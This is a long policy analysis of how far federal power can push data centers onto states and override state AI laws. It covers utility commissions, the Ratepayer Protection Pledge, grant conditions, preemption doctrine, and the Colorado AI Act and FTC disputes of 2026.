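The federal government's authority is strongest on its own land. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that federal laws governing this land override conflicting state laws, so a state probably couldn't use zoning to block a data center that Congress had authorized the Energy Department to host.

But a state can apply many of its environmental rules. In 1987 the Court let California require an environmental permit for a private mine in a national forest, while assuming that the state could not use its land-use plans to forbid the mine. The Clean Air Act also requires federal facilities to follow state air pollution rules. A state could delay a data center's gas plant by reviewing its air permit slowly, but it couldn't set stricter rules only for federal projects.

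Electricity gives the state more leverage. The Paducah campus would be on federal land and have new gas plants at or near the site, but it would buy its power through local cooperatives. When the Energy Department announced the project in July, the Kentucky Public Service Commission still had to approve the power agreement. A developer could try to avoid needing that approval by generating all its own power, but it would then lose the grid as a backup.

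Paducah is a weak test of state resistance. Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, said in the Energy Department's announcement that the state and local officials he had spoken to were strongly supportive. Portsmouth may be a better test because of the conditions Ohio's next governor, Amy Acton, wants to impose, although the site already meets one of them by reusing old industrial land.

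### A state commission that refuses power

A state utility commission could reject a data center's power contract or refuse to let the utility build a plant to supply the data center. FERC can't overrule either decision merely because the data center would use interstate transmission lines. Congress left retail sales to the states and barred FERC from ordering a transmission owner to deliver power directly to a retail customer.

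The energy secretary can order companies to generate or deliver electricity in an emergency, but only temporarily. A new data center's need for power is not obviously an emergency, and a company would be unwise to invest billions of dollars based on a temporary order.

The company can appeal to a state court, where the commission would have to justify its decision with evidence. It can also build its own power plant. FERC could help by approving an interstate gas pipeline to the plant, even if the state objected to the route. But in many states, an outside firm that owned the plant and sold power to the data center would count as a utility and need the commission's permission. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has proposed reducing federal regulation of data centers that supply their own power, according to Reason, but state rules would still apply.

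In states like Ohio, where customers can choose their electricity supplier, a commission has less say over who sells the power. It still regulates the local utility that owns the wires.

### A willing governor and an unwilling town

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data center construction. A governor who accepts Trump's offer is therefore likely to face some local opposition. Governors generally can't force a project on a town unless the legislature passes a law overriding the town.

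Some state constitutions also protect local self-government. Ohio's gives cities and villages more protection than townships, and the legislature would normally need a general law that applies statewide to override a city or village.

Several states have limited local power to block housing, with some success, according to Reason. New York has an office that can override local rejections of renewable energy projects, and a legislature could create a similar office for data centers. But local control has defenders close to Trump. In October John Rich, a country singer who serves as Trump's envoy to rural landowners, joined a discussion of the New York office at which an activist called for abolishing it, Heatmap News reported.

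Reason doubts that many states will override towns on data centers. State politicians have often been friendlier to housing than local politicians, but a growing number of governors have joined the opposition to data centers.

Texas may provide an early test of whether a state will override a city's ban on data centers. San Marcos became the first city in the state to ban them when it excluded them from its zoning rules, and State Senator Paul Bettencourt, a Republican, promised a legal challenge, according to *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge* (Hallas, 2026). If existing state law does not invalidate the ban, the legislature could pass a law that does, but its members would then have to defend forcing data centers on a city that had voted to keep them out. A governor who wants data centers may find it easier to direct companies to towns that want them,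 as Umatilla does.

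## What working with willing states can mean

Trump offered in his post to "work with" willing states but named no program. A governor who wants data centers and takes up the offer would have to look at what the Trump administration already does with states. So far, this has mostly been voluntary promises about electricity bills and threats to withhold money over state AI laws.

### Cooperation, rewards and penalties

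A state and the federal government cooperate when they pursue a shared goal and either can withdraw without losing anything. A reward is something a state gets only if it does what Washington wants, while a penalty takes away something the state would otherwise have had.

Whether a funding condition is a reward or a penalty depends on what states were already due to receive. If Congress creates a new fund for states that approve data centers quickly, a state that refuses is no worse off than before. If Congress has already allotted the money to all 50 states and a federal agency then limits it to the quick ones, the slow states lose money they were counting on. Courts are more suspicious of the second kind of condition.

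| Federal tool | Type | What the state gives | What the state gets | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Cooperation | Governor's promise to protect household bills | Companies' promise to pay their own costs | Nobody |
| January 2026 agreement on the PJM grid | Cooperation | Support for changes to the power market | Lower power costs, if PJM makes the changes | Nobody |
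| Faster federal permits and leases of federal land | Cooperation | Nothing | Quicker decisions on some projects | Federal agencies |
| Advice to weigh state AI rules when awarding grants | Reward or penalty | Lighter AI rules | A better chance of some grants | Nobody directly |
| Condition on leftover broadband money | Penalty | No AI laws the administration considers onerous | Access to money Congress provided | Commerce Department |

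Any of these tools could change a state's decision if it changed the costs or gains enough. In the earlier example of two competing states, hosting all the data centers was worth $100 million before other costs, so a state whose other costs were $120 million should refuse. A federal grant of more than $20 million would make hosting worthwhile, and so would a promise by companies to pay more than $20 million of the costs, if they kept it.

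### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Trump introduced the pledge in his February 2026 State of the Union speech. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at a White House event on March 4, according to the EPA (2026). Governors, utilities and data center developers joined on July 23.

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) has five commitments. Companies agree to build, bring or buy all the new power their data centers need, to pay for the power lines and grid upgrades, and to pay for this power and equipment even if they don't use it. They also agree to hire and train local workers and, whenever possible, to share backup generators during power shortages.

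The promise to pay for unused power addresses the risk that a data center needs less than its owner expected. Suppose a utility builds a plant and power lines for one data center that cost $60 million a year, and the data center uses only half the power. If the owner pays only for what it uses, other customers might have to cover the remaining $30 million. Under the pledge, the owner would pay the full $60 million. This protects households only as long as the owner can pay, and the pledge does not require a deposit or a financial guarantee.

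The power also has to come from "new or otherwise additive power plants". If a company bought the output of an existing nuclear plant, the plant's previous customers would need to find other electricity, probably at a higher price. But the pledge sets no deadline for the new plants to start running. A data center may open years before its power plant does, and wholesale prices could rise in the meantime.

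The governors signed a separate one-paragraph addendum promising to carry out the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". They did not promise to approve data centers, speed up permits, offer tax breaks or repeal AI laws, and they received no money or federal permits in return.

A governor can therefore sign the pledge and still turn data centers away. Greg Abbott of Texas joined on July 23 and paused approvals 11 days later. Mike DeWine of Ohio had already halted new tax exemptions when he signed. If Trump counts the signers' states as willing, he is using a loose definition.

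Nobody can sue a company for breaking the pledge, which Boak and Daly describe as nonbinding. On March 4 Trump issued a proclamation declaring that the pledge carries out national policy, but a proclamation can't create a legal duty for companies unless a statute allows it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, was wrong to say that everyone involved "will be required" to cover their own costs.

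On its web page for the *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, the White House responds to skeptics who doubted that anyone could enforce the pledge, since state regulators and electricity buyers and sellers determine prices. It says all of these groups have now made commitments. But the page lists governors, technology companies, utilities and developers as participants, not the state utility commissions that approve retail rates. Governors appoint the commissioners in most states, and voters elect them in some others, including Georgia and Louisiana. Either way, a governor generally can't order a commission to approve a particular rate.

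Governors and utilities may still help. Jeff Dennis, who leads the Electricity Customer Alliance, said in NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities* that their signatures make "a meaningful difference" because the signers can press for progress at the institutions that have authority. He was less sure about the promise that data centers will bring their own power. Some utilities that signed may not want their customers to buy electricity directly from someone else.

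### The governors who signed

All 23 governors who signed are Republicans. According to States Newsroom's *GOP govs join Trump pledge designed to shield ratepayers* (2026), the only Republican governors who declined were Ron DeSantis of Florida, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire and Phil Scott of Vermont.

No Democrat signed the July pledge, and it isn't clear that any had the chance. Spokespeople for Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Wes Moore of Maryland told NOTUS that the White House had not invited them. *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (Guillén, 2026) reports that other Democratic governors also said they had heard nothing from the White House. Trump's November offer to "the many States" that want to be rich doesn't mention party, but in July willingness apparently wasn't enough for a Democrat to be included.

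Just over half of the signers will still be governors at the end of January 2027.

| Governor at the end of January 2027 | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| The governor who signed | 12 | Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, North Dakota, South Dakota, Utah, West Virginia |
| A new Republican | 5 | Alabama, Oklahoma, South Carolina, Tennessee, Wyoming |
| A new Democrat | 6 | Alaska, Georgia, Iowa, Nevada, Ohio, Texas |

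Eight of the 12 who remain were not up for election this year. Jim Pillen won reelection in Nebraska (Associated Press, *Republican Jim Pillen wins reelection for governor in Nebraska*, 2026), and Larry Rhoden won a full term in South Dakota (South Dakota Searchlight, *Republican Gov. Larry Rhoden wins four more years leading South Dakota*, 2026). Sarah Sanders of Arkansas and Brad Little of Idaho also kept their jobs. Abbott and Joe Lombardo of Nevada lost (Gooding, *Map shows Democratic governors' dramatic surge amid GOP wipeout*, 2026). The other nine who are leaving office did not run.

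In November, the Democrats gained governorships only in states whose governors had signed the pledge. Their wins may have had little to do with it, since the party also made large gains in Congress, but Trump will lose his partners in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, three of the most important states for data centers. The new governors aren't bound by their predecessors' promises, but they may agree with them, since Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Amy Acton in Ohio have already made similar demands of developers.

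### Whether the pledge has lowered bills

The administration measures the pledge mainly by who has signed it. On July 23 the White House counted at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, Boak and Daly reported. NOTUS also counted 106 energy cooperatives. The White House now lists more than 300 participating organizations. It says they cover about 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses, and that the pledge protects 263 million people. These figures describe how many customers the signers serve and don't measure whether households save money.

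No published evidence appears to show that the pledge has changed anyone's electricity bill. It would be early for that, since a utility may need months to get a new rate approved and years to build a power plant.

The pledge's effect will also be hard to separate from what companies were already doing. In the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026), PPL, a utility that operates in Pennsylvania and elsewhere, said it was an "early mover" in creating special rates for large customers, and Indiana Michigan Power said it was "reaffirming the approach it is already taking". In 2025, before the pledge, Ohio regulators approved strict payment terms for large data centers served by AEP Ohio. If households served by these utilities end up better off, the state regulators who made the rates enforceable should get much of the credit.

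Governor Jeff Landry of Louisiana said a deal between Richland Parish and Meta had raised enough revenue to pay local teachers five-figure bonuses, according to NOTUS. But Meta announced that project in December 2024, more than a year before Trump's pledge. His example supports Trump's claim that data centers can enrich a community, but it is little evidence of what a state gains by signing.

National price figures from politicians and campaigners don't settle the matter either. Climate Power, an environmental group, said in July that electricity prices had risen 18% on average since Trump took office. Energy Secretary Chris Wright complained of a rise of nearly 30% under President Biden. States Newsroom reports both numbers. Many things affect electricity prices, including the cost of gas and storm repairs, and both figures mostly or entirely cover months before the pledge. A better test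 would take similar areas with new data centers and compare bills from utilities that changed their rates after signing with bills from utilities that did not.

Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for a California consumer group, told Boak and Daly that technology companies were signing the pledge while "simultaneously opposing efforts at the state level" to make them keep their promises. A company could have good reasons to oppose a particular bill and still keep its word, but a law would better protect households in California. In Florida, DeSantis didn't sign the pledge, but in May he signed a law that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs on to residents and small businesses.

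Congress may write part of the pledge into law. In July the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 52–0 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would require state regulators to consider making data centers pay for their own electricity and infrastructure, according to States Newsroom. Regulators could still reject the idea. Congress used the same approach in a 1978 energy law, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1982. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objected that the committee had narrowed the bill to data centers when other large customers also raise costs.

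### The January agreement on the PJM grid

The administration had already worked with governors of both parties on electricity prices. In January 2026 it signed a statement of principles with all 13 governors in the region served by the grid operator PJM, White House spokesperson Taylor Rogers told Boak and Daly. By July, nine of the 13 states had Democratic governors. Only the four Republican governors, from Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia, signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

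The EPA says the governors and the administration wanted more than $15 billion of new power plants in the region. Data centers would pay for the plants built for them, whether or not they used the power. The agreement also called for a cap on what existing plants earn in PJM's capacity market, where PJM pays power plants in advance for promising to be available when demand is high.

The cap matters because a capacity market normally pays old and new plants the same price. In an example with invented numbers, PJM already pays for 135 gigawatts and needs 5 more, and investors will build only if the price rises by $100 per megawatt per day. Paying that increase to all 140 gigawatts would cost customers an extra $5.1 billion a year, compared with about $183 million if only the new plants received it.

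Treating the plants differently could therefore save customers a lot of money. But if the cap is too low, owners of old plants may close them sooner, leaving the region with less power. Investors may also wonder whether politicians will later cap the earnings of plants built today.

The administration has given two different accounts of the result. The White House's March fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), said the intervention "will drive" the largest development of power plants in American history. The EPA still listed the agreement among Trump's achievements on July 23, but on the same day Rogers complained that PJM had failed to implement the principles and urged it to do so "before it is too late".

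Both accounts can be true, because the agreement was a joint request to PJM. Neither the president nor the governors run the grid, and PJM needs FERC's approval to change its market rules. Still, the agreement shows that Trump and Democratic governors can work together when both want lower electricity bills, without having to agree that refusing a data center is foolish.

### Funding preferences and the broadband condition

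Trump's main attempts to use money as leverage over states concern their AI laws. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of policies for speeding up AI development. Within the limits of the law, it advised agencies with some discretion over AI-related grants to consider a state's AI rules when awarding them, and to limit funding if those rules might make it less effective.

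An agency could follow this advice without excluding any state. Suppose it scores applications out of 100 and reserves five points for light AI regulation. A state with strict rules whose project earns 91 points would lose to a state with light rules whose project earns 88, because the extra five points raise the second state's score to 93. The losing state might never learn why unless the agency published its scores.

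In December 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trump also told agencies to examine whether they could limit other discretionary grants to states that don't pass such laws or that agree not to enforce them.

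The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. Congress created it in 2021 with $42.45 billion, mostly to bring fast internet to homes without it. In 2025 the Commerce Department told states to choose cheaper projects, which left about $21 billion unneeded for building networks. Trump's condition applies only to these leftover "non-deployment" funds, so a state with strict AI laws can keep the money for its networks.

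The order named one state law as an example of the problem, Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but did not list the states that would lose money. By early December 2026 no state appears to have lost a specific sum because of the condition, and no court appears to have ruled on it. The threat may still influence legislators who are counting on the money. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May. It is hard to say how much the broadband money contributed, because the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had also sued over the original, and Governor Jared Polis had doubts about it when he signed it.

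The condition on leftover broadband money has little to do with data centers. A state that welcomes every data center could lose the money because of an AI law, while a state that bans them but has no such law could keep it. If Trump meant data centers in his post, he has no comparable financial penalty for the leaders he called foolish.

### Limits on conditions

Under Supreme Court precedent, Congress can pay states to adopt a policy that it could not order them to adopt. A state can turn down the money, so its officials remain responsible for the choice. Three cases set the main limits on this power.

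In *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1981), residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities claimed that a federal grant law gave them a right to better treatment in less restrictive surroundings. The Supreme Court ruled against them because Congress had not clearly made that right a condition of the grant. It compared federal grants to contracts and reasoned that a state can't knowingly accept terms it doesn't understand. For the same reason, the federal government may not surprise states with new conditions after they have accepted a grant.

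In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court said such spending must serve the general welfare, and the conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the money. Congress also may not pay a state to violate the Constitution or offer so much that it effectively compels the state to agree. The Court found the drinking-age condition related closely enough to road safety because drinking by young people made highways more dangerous.

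The Court first found a condition too coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Under the Affordable Care Act, a state that refused to expand Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, could lose the new funds and all its existing Medicaid money, which could be more than 10% of its budget. Seven justices agreed that this threat left states no real choice. South Dakota, in the earlier case, had stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget. The Court did not say exactly where between those two levels a condition becomes coercive.

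All three cases were about conditions in laws that Congress passed. When a president adds a condition himself, a state can also argue that he is using Congress's power over spending. In 2018 a federal appeals court in California ruled for San Francisco on this ground, after Trump tried to withhold grants from cities that limited their help with immigration enforcement. In 2020 an appeals court in New York let the Justice Department put immigration conditions on one police grant because it read the grant law as allowing them. The outcome depends largely on how much discretion Congress gave the agency.

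A state challenging the broadband condition would have several good arguments. In 2021, Congress set a formula for dividing the money and said nothing about AI laws. States had applied and made their plans before Trump signed his order, so the condition could be the kind of surprise that *Pennhurst* forbids. "Onerous" is also too vague for a legislature to know in advance which laws would cost the state money.

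The administration could answer that Congress gave the Commerce Department a say in how states use leftover funds. It also argues that conflicting state AI rules hold back services that depend on fast internet, which would relate the condition to the program. That connection is weaker than the one between drinking and road safety, because fiber-optic cable works just as well in a state with strict AI laws.

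Coercion would be the state's weakest argument. A one-time loss of $400 million would be 1% of a $40 billion annual budget. That share is much closer to South Dakota's highway money than to Medicaid funding.

### A grant for states that welcome data centers

Trump could make his offer more concrete with a grant reserved for willing states. For example, Congress could create a $2 billion fund to upgrade power grids and train electricians. To qualify, a state would have to decide on every complete data center application within 180 days and have no statewide moratorium.

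This grant would probably survive a challenge. The conditions are clear, and a state's approval process affects whether new grid equipment would be useful. Because the money is new, a state that declined would keep everything it already had. If a state accepted, its legislature might have to override local moratoriums or set deadlines for county boards, but that would be the state's choice.

Small changes could make the grant unlawful. If Congress offered the money to states that "welcome" data centers and didn't define the word, a governor couldn't know whether a water permit or a union labor rule would disqualify the state. If Congress took existing school lunch money from states with moratoriums, it would have trouble explaining how school lunches relate to data centers. If it threatened all of a state's Medicaid funds, the condition would be unrelated to Medicaid and almost certainly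 coercive.

Trump couldn't create the $2 billion fund by executive order, because only Congress can appropriate the money. He could look for an existing grant program that gives officials enough discretion to favor some states. If Congress had told the Energy Department to fund the projects most likely to improve the grid quickly, officials could reasonably prefer states that approve power lines without long delays. They would struggle to defend giving a state extra points because its governor praises data centers. If Congress had set a formula for dividing the money, officials couldn't favor any state.

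A grant would also have to be large enough to matter. Divided equally among 40 willing states, $2 billion would give each $50 million, less than some states give up in taxes on a single large data center campus. That might persuade an undecided governor, but Hinojosa or Acton would be unlikely to drop a campaign promise for it.

### What followed the post

As of December 5, no executive order, grant program or appropriation for willing states appears to have followed Trump's November 6 post. The grid operators' November 16 proposals came from a proceeding Wright had started a year earlier. When Trump returned to the subject on November 20, he told communities to take the companies' money and offered them no federal money.

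States can already get some federal help without showing they are willing. In May the EPA published an online map showing which agency issues each environmental permit at a given location. It also has a tool for finding polluted industrial sites that a developer could reuse. Local opponents of a data center can use both tools as easily as its developer can.

Trump could act on his promise without a new law by inviting the incoming Democratic governors to sign the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. A new grant would need approval from Congress, which from January would require Democratic votes.

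## Federal attempts to override state AI laws without Congress

Trump has offered little to willing states but has put a good deal of effort into fighting state AI laws. Because Congress has not overridden these laws, his administration has tried an executive order, a lawsuit and a proposed federal agency policy since December 2025. As of early December 2026, none of these appears to have led a court to strike down a state AI law.

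### The argument over fifty sets of rules

In Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump argued that 50 different sets of rules make it hard for companies, especially start-ups, to comply. He also argued that some states push companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct beyond their own borders. The administration counted more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, according to HSToday's *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Most bills never become law, so that number exaggerates what companies have to obey, but it shows how quickly the rules could multiply.

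The cost of a patchwork of state AI laws depends mostly on how much the rules differ. Suppose 20 states each require an AI company to file a yearly risk report that costs $25,000 to prepare. If every state requires different information, the company pays $500,000 a year, which is trivial for OpenAI but could be ruinous for a start-up with ten employees. If all 20 accept the same report, the company pays little more than $25,000.

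When state rules differ only in strictness, a company can follow the strictest one everywhere. But then one state in effect sets the rule for the whole country, and voters elsewhere have no say in it. If two states' rules contradict each other, the company has to sell different versions of its product or leave one of the states.

Critics reply that the president can't repeal a state law. Four days after Trump signed the order, Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", Broadband Breakfast reports. Trump partly conceded this in the order. He told his advisers to draft a law for Congress to pass, and presented the other steps as a way to check the worst state laws "until such a national standard exists".

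The patchwork of state AI laws is a good reason for Congress to consider a national law, but a judge can't strike down a state law just because it adds to the patchwork. The administration has to show that the state law conflicts with a federal law or the Constitution.

### Express, field and conflict preemption

Federal law can preempt state law in three ways.

Express preemption happens when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something. In 1976, Congress barred states from imposing medical device requirements that differ from federal ones or add to them. Some AI programs that read medical scans count as medical devices. If one had gone through the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process, a state probably couldn't require its maker to meet a different standard of accuracy.

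Courts infer field preemption, even without an explicit ban on state laws, when federal regulation of a subject is so complete that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the federal government occupies the field of nuclear safety, so a state that set its own safety standards for AI controlling a nuclear reactor would probably lose in court.

Conflict preemption applies when a company can't obey both a federal law and a state law. Federal law requires a lender that refuses someone a loan to explain why, even if an AI model made the decision. If a state prohibited lenders from revealing the reasons for a model's decision, the federal law would override the state's. Courts also find a conflict when a state law seriously obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, even if a company could obey both laws.

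All three depend on a valid federal law. The Constitution places itself, federal laws made under it, and treaties above state law, but it does not list executive orders. A federal agency can preempt state law with a regulation, but only if Congress has given it authority over the subject.

In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court let Kansas prosecute immigrants for using other people's Social Security numbers to get jobs. The immigrants had argued that the prosecutions interfered with federal immigration enforcement, but the Court explained that federal laws override state law and the enforcement priorities of federal officials do not. Trump's policy of "minimally burdensome" AI regulation is also a priority. Congress has passed no general AI statute to back it, so his lawyers have to find support in older laws written for other purposes.

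### The interstate commerce argument

The administration has another argument that doesn't require a federal statute, based on the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule courts have long inferred from Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce between states. It bars states from discriminating against that commerce or burdening it too heavily, even when Congress hasn't acted.

The argument that state laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce seems to suit AI well. A developer in California trains one model and sells it in every state, so a rule in New York may change what people in Ohio get. But the Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

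California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so most of the farmers who had to change their barns were outside California. Pork producers admitted that the law treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike, but argued that a state may not in practice control business beyond its borders. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule, noting that many ordinary state laws affect how companies behave in other states.

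The producers also relied on a 1970 test under which a state law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. They lost this argument too, five votes to four. Some justices in the majority thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against the moral benefit of treating pigs better, and others thought the producers had not shown a large enough burden on interstate commerce.

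After *Ross*, a state can probably require any AI model offered to its residents to meet a safety standard, even if the developer then changes the model for everyone. Courts would still be likely to strike down a law that favored local AI companies over those from other states, or one that regulated a model nobody trained, sold or used in the state.

The balancing test also survives, since six justices accepted it in some form, and the four dissenters would have let the pork producers try to meet it. An AI company might do better than the pork producers if it had strong evidence about costs. A developer can add a required notice or filter just for users in one state, but if the state requires changes to how the model is trained, a separate version for that state could be extremely expensive. The company would have to prove those costs separately for each law it challenged, and a state that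 can point to a concrete danger to its residents has a good defense.

### What Executive Order 14365 set in motion

In the order, Trump gave four parts of the government tasks, most with deadlines. The White House published his advisers' proposal for Congress in March 2026.

| Task | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general creates a task force to sue over state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9; no ruling against a state |
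| Commerce Department lists onerous state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | No list appears to be public |
| Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Does not appear to have started |
| Federal Trade Commission explains when its statute preempts state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Proposed on July 1; not final |

The attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force with a one-page memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force's "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy. The memo lists interstate commerce, preemption by existing federal regulations, and any other legal defect as possible grounds. The attorney general or a deputy would lead the group, with lawyers from several parts of the department. The White House's special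 adviser for AI would help identify laws to challenge.

The Commerce Department was supposed to supply some of the targets. Trump told it to identify, at a minimum, laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. The disclosure laws could include safety laws in California and New York, which require developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage serious risks. The department had not published its evaluation by late April, seven weeks after the deadline, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). There is no sign that it has published it since.

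That delay has held up other parts of the order. The condition on leftover broadband money applies to states whose laws are on the list, so no state can be sure it is affected until the list exists. The Federal Communications Commission's 90 days also begin only when the list comes out.

Trump wants the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, but it is unclear whether the commission has the authority to set one. Congress gave it authority over communications by wire and radio, and an AI model is not obviously either. Judges would have to decide for themselves whether the law covers AI models, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The commission could argue that people use most AI models over communications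 networks, but the same reasoning would let it regulate banking websites.

### Colorado's AI Act

The administration's main court case was against Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act was the first comprehensive American law on algorithmic discrimination, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). KUNC's *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI in effort to block Colorado AI* (2026) describes such discrimination as biased computer results that disadvantage certain people, especially because of traits like race. The act covered "high-risk" AI systems that help make decisions about education, jobs, financial services, healthcare and housing. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to disclose information and take steps to reduce the risk of discrimination.

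A system can produce such results without anyone intending it. Suppose an employer uses an AI program to choose whom to interview from 100 men and 100 women who are equally qualified. The program has no data on applicants' sex, but it has learned to rank people lower if they have gaps in their work history. It picks 60 men and 30 women, because more of the women took time off to raise children. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Colorado's act would have required the developer and the employer to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful disparate impact.

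Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, arguing among other things that an AI model is a form of expression and that the act violated the company's right to free speech. On April 24 the federal government asked to join the case on xAI's side, as the Department of Justice announced in *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026).

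The department based its claim on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits when a state may treat people differently because of traits such as race and sex. It argued that the act both compelled and authorized discrimination, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) explains. The department reasoned that a company would have to consider race and sex to prevent unintended differences between groups. The act also exempted systems designed to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. The claim didn't depend on preemption or interstate commerce, the two grounds that Trump's order names.

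Colorado had a reasonable answer to the claim about compulsion. In the hiring example, the company could tell the program to ignore gaps in work history, which would apply the same rule to every applicant. The department's argument would be stronger if the company could comply only by adding points to women's scores. Federal employment law has also prohibited some unintentional disparate impact since a 1971 Supreme Court ruling, and Congress wrote that rule into statute in 1991. If a judge had found Colorado's duty unconstitutional, the federal rule might have been open to challenge too. The diversity exemption was probably more vulnerable, because in 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against colleges that considered race in admissions.

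On the afternoon the Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado's AI act, the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, voluntarily agreed with xAI not to enforce the act, according to Cole, in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. Within hours, Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let the department join and suspended the deadlines in the case. The act had been due to take effect on June 30.

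On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reports. Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled on xAI's claims or the department's.

The administration can fairly count this as a success, since a law Trump singled out was gone 20 days after the Justice Department joined the case. The department's contribution is less clear. Colorado's legislature had already postponed the act in 2025, before Trump signed his order, because businesses and the governor were unhappy with it. Without a ruling, the department has no precedent to use against another state. A case against a state willing to keep defending its law would better test the department's arguments.

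### The trade commission's proposed statement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took up Colorado's law again in July, this time with a preemption argument. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed by a 2–0 vote on July 1, applied that ban to companies that sell AI.

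The FTC argues that if people reasonably expect an AI system to give accurate and objective answers, a company that secretly steers the answers toward an ideological goal may be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. It says Colorado's law seems to coerce companies in this way, and it considers such laws "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation, according to its announcement.

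The FTC Act has no express preemption clause, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) points out, so the commission has to show an implied conflict with state law. The commission's own proposed statement makes that difficult. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) quotes the commission as accepting that a company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by being truthful about its model's aims. The company in the hiring example could adjust its program to satisfy Colorado and tell employers that it had done so. It would then be obeying both laws, which would conflict only if Colorado prohibited the disclosure.

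Westword's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* notes that Colorado had already repealed the original rules. The commission's proposed statement targets the revised act, Senate Bill 26-189, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. The revised act relies mainly on notices, so it seems less likely than the old law to make a company change its model's answers.

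The dispute is partly about what counts as accurate. The administration says laws like Colorado's force models to produce false results. That could happen if a company had to hide a real difference between two applicants' ability to repay a loan. But a model can also be biased because its data are poor. A hiring program trained on the decisions of managers who undervalued women may predict those managers' choices well and still be bad at picking good employees. Correcting that bias would make the program more accurate for the employer's purpose. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects that the commission treats any attempt to reduce bias as a loss of accuracy, contrary to more than a decade of research.

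EPIC (2026) told the commission that it has no authority to preempt state laws and that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive. The digital rights group EFF (2026) agreed about the limits of the commission's authority and also objected on free speech grounds. It argued that the proposal would make a federal agency the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, and that its vague wording would let officials informally pressure companies over answers they dislike.

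Miller and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns*, found that even people who want the federal government to override state AI laws worried about free speech or thought the FTC's proposal might not work. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, had warned five months earlier that the commission's power to override state laws is limited (Jung, 2026, *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited*).

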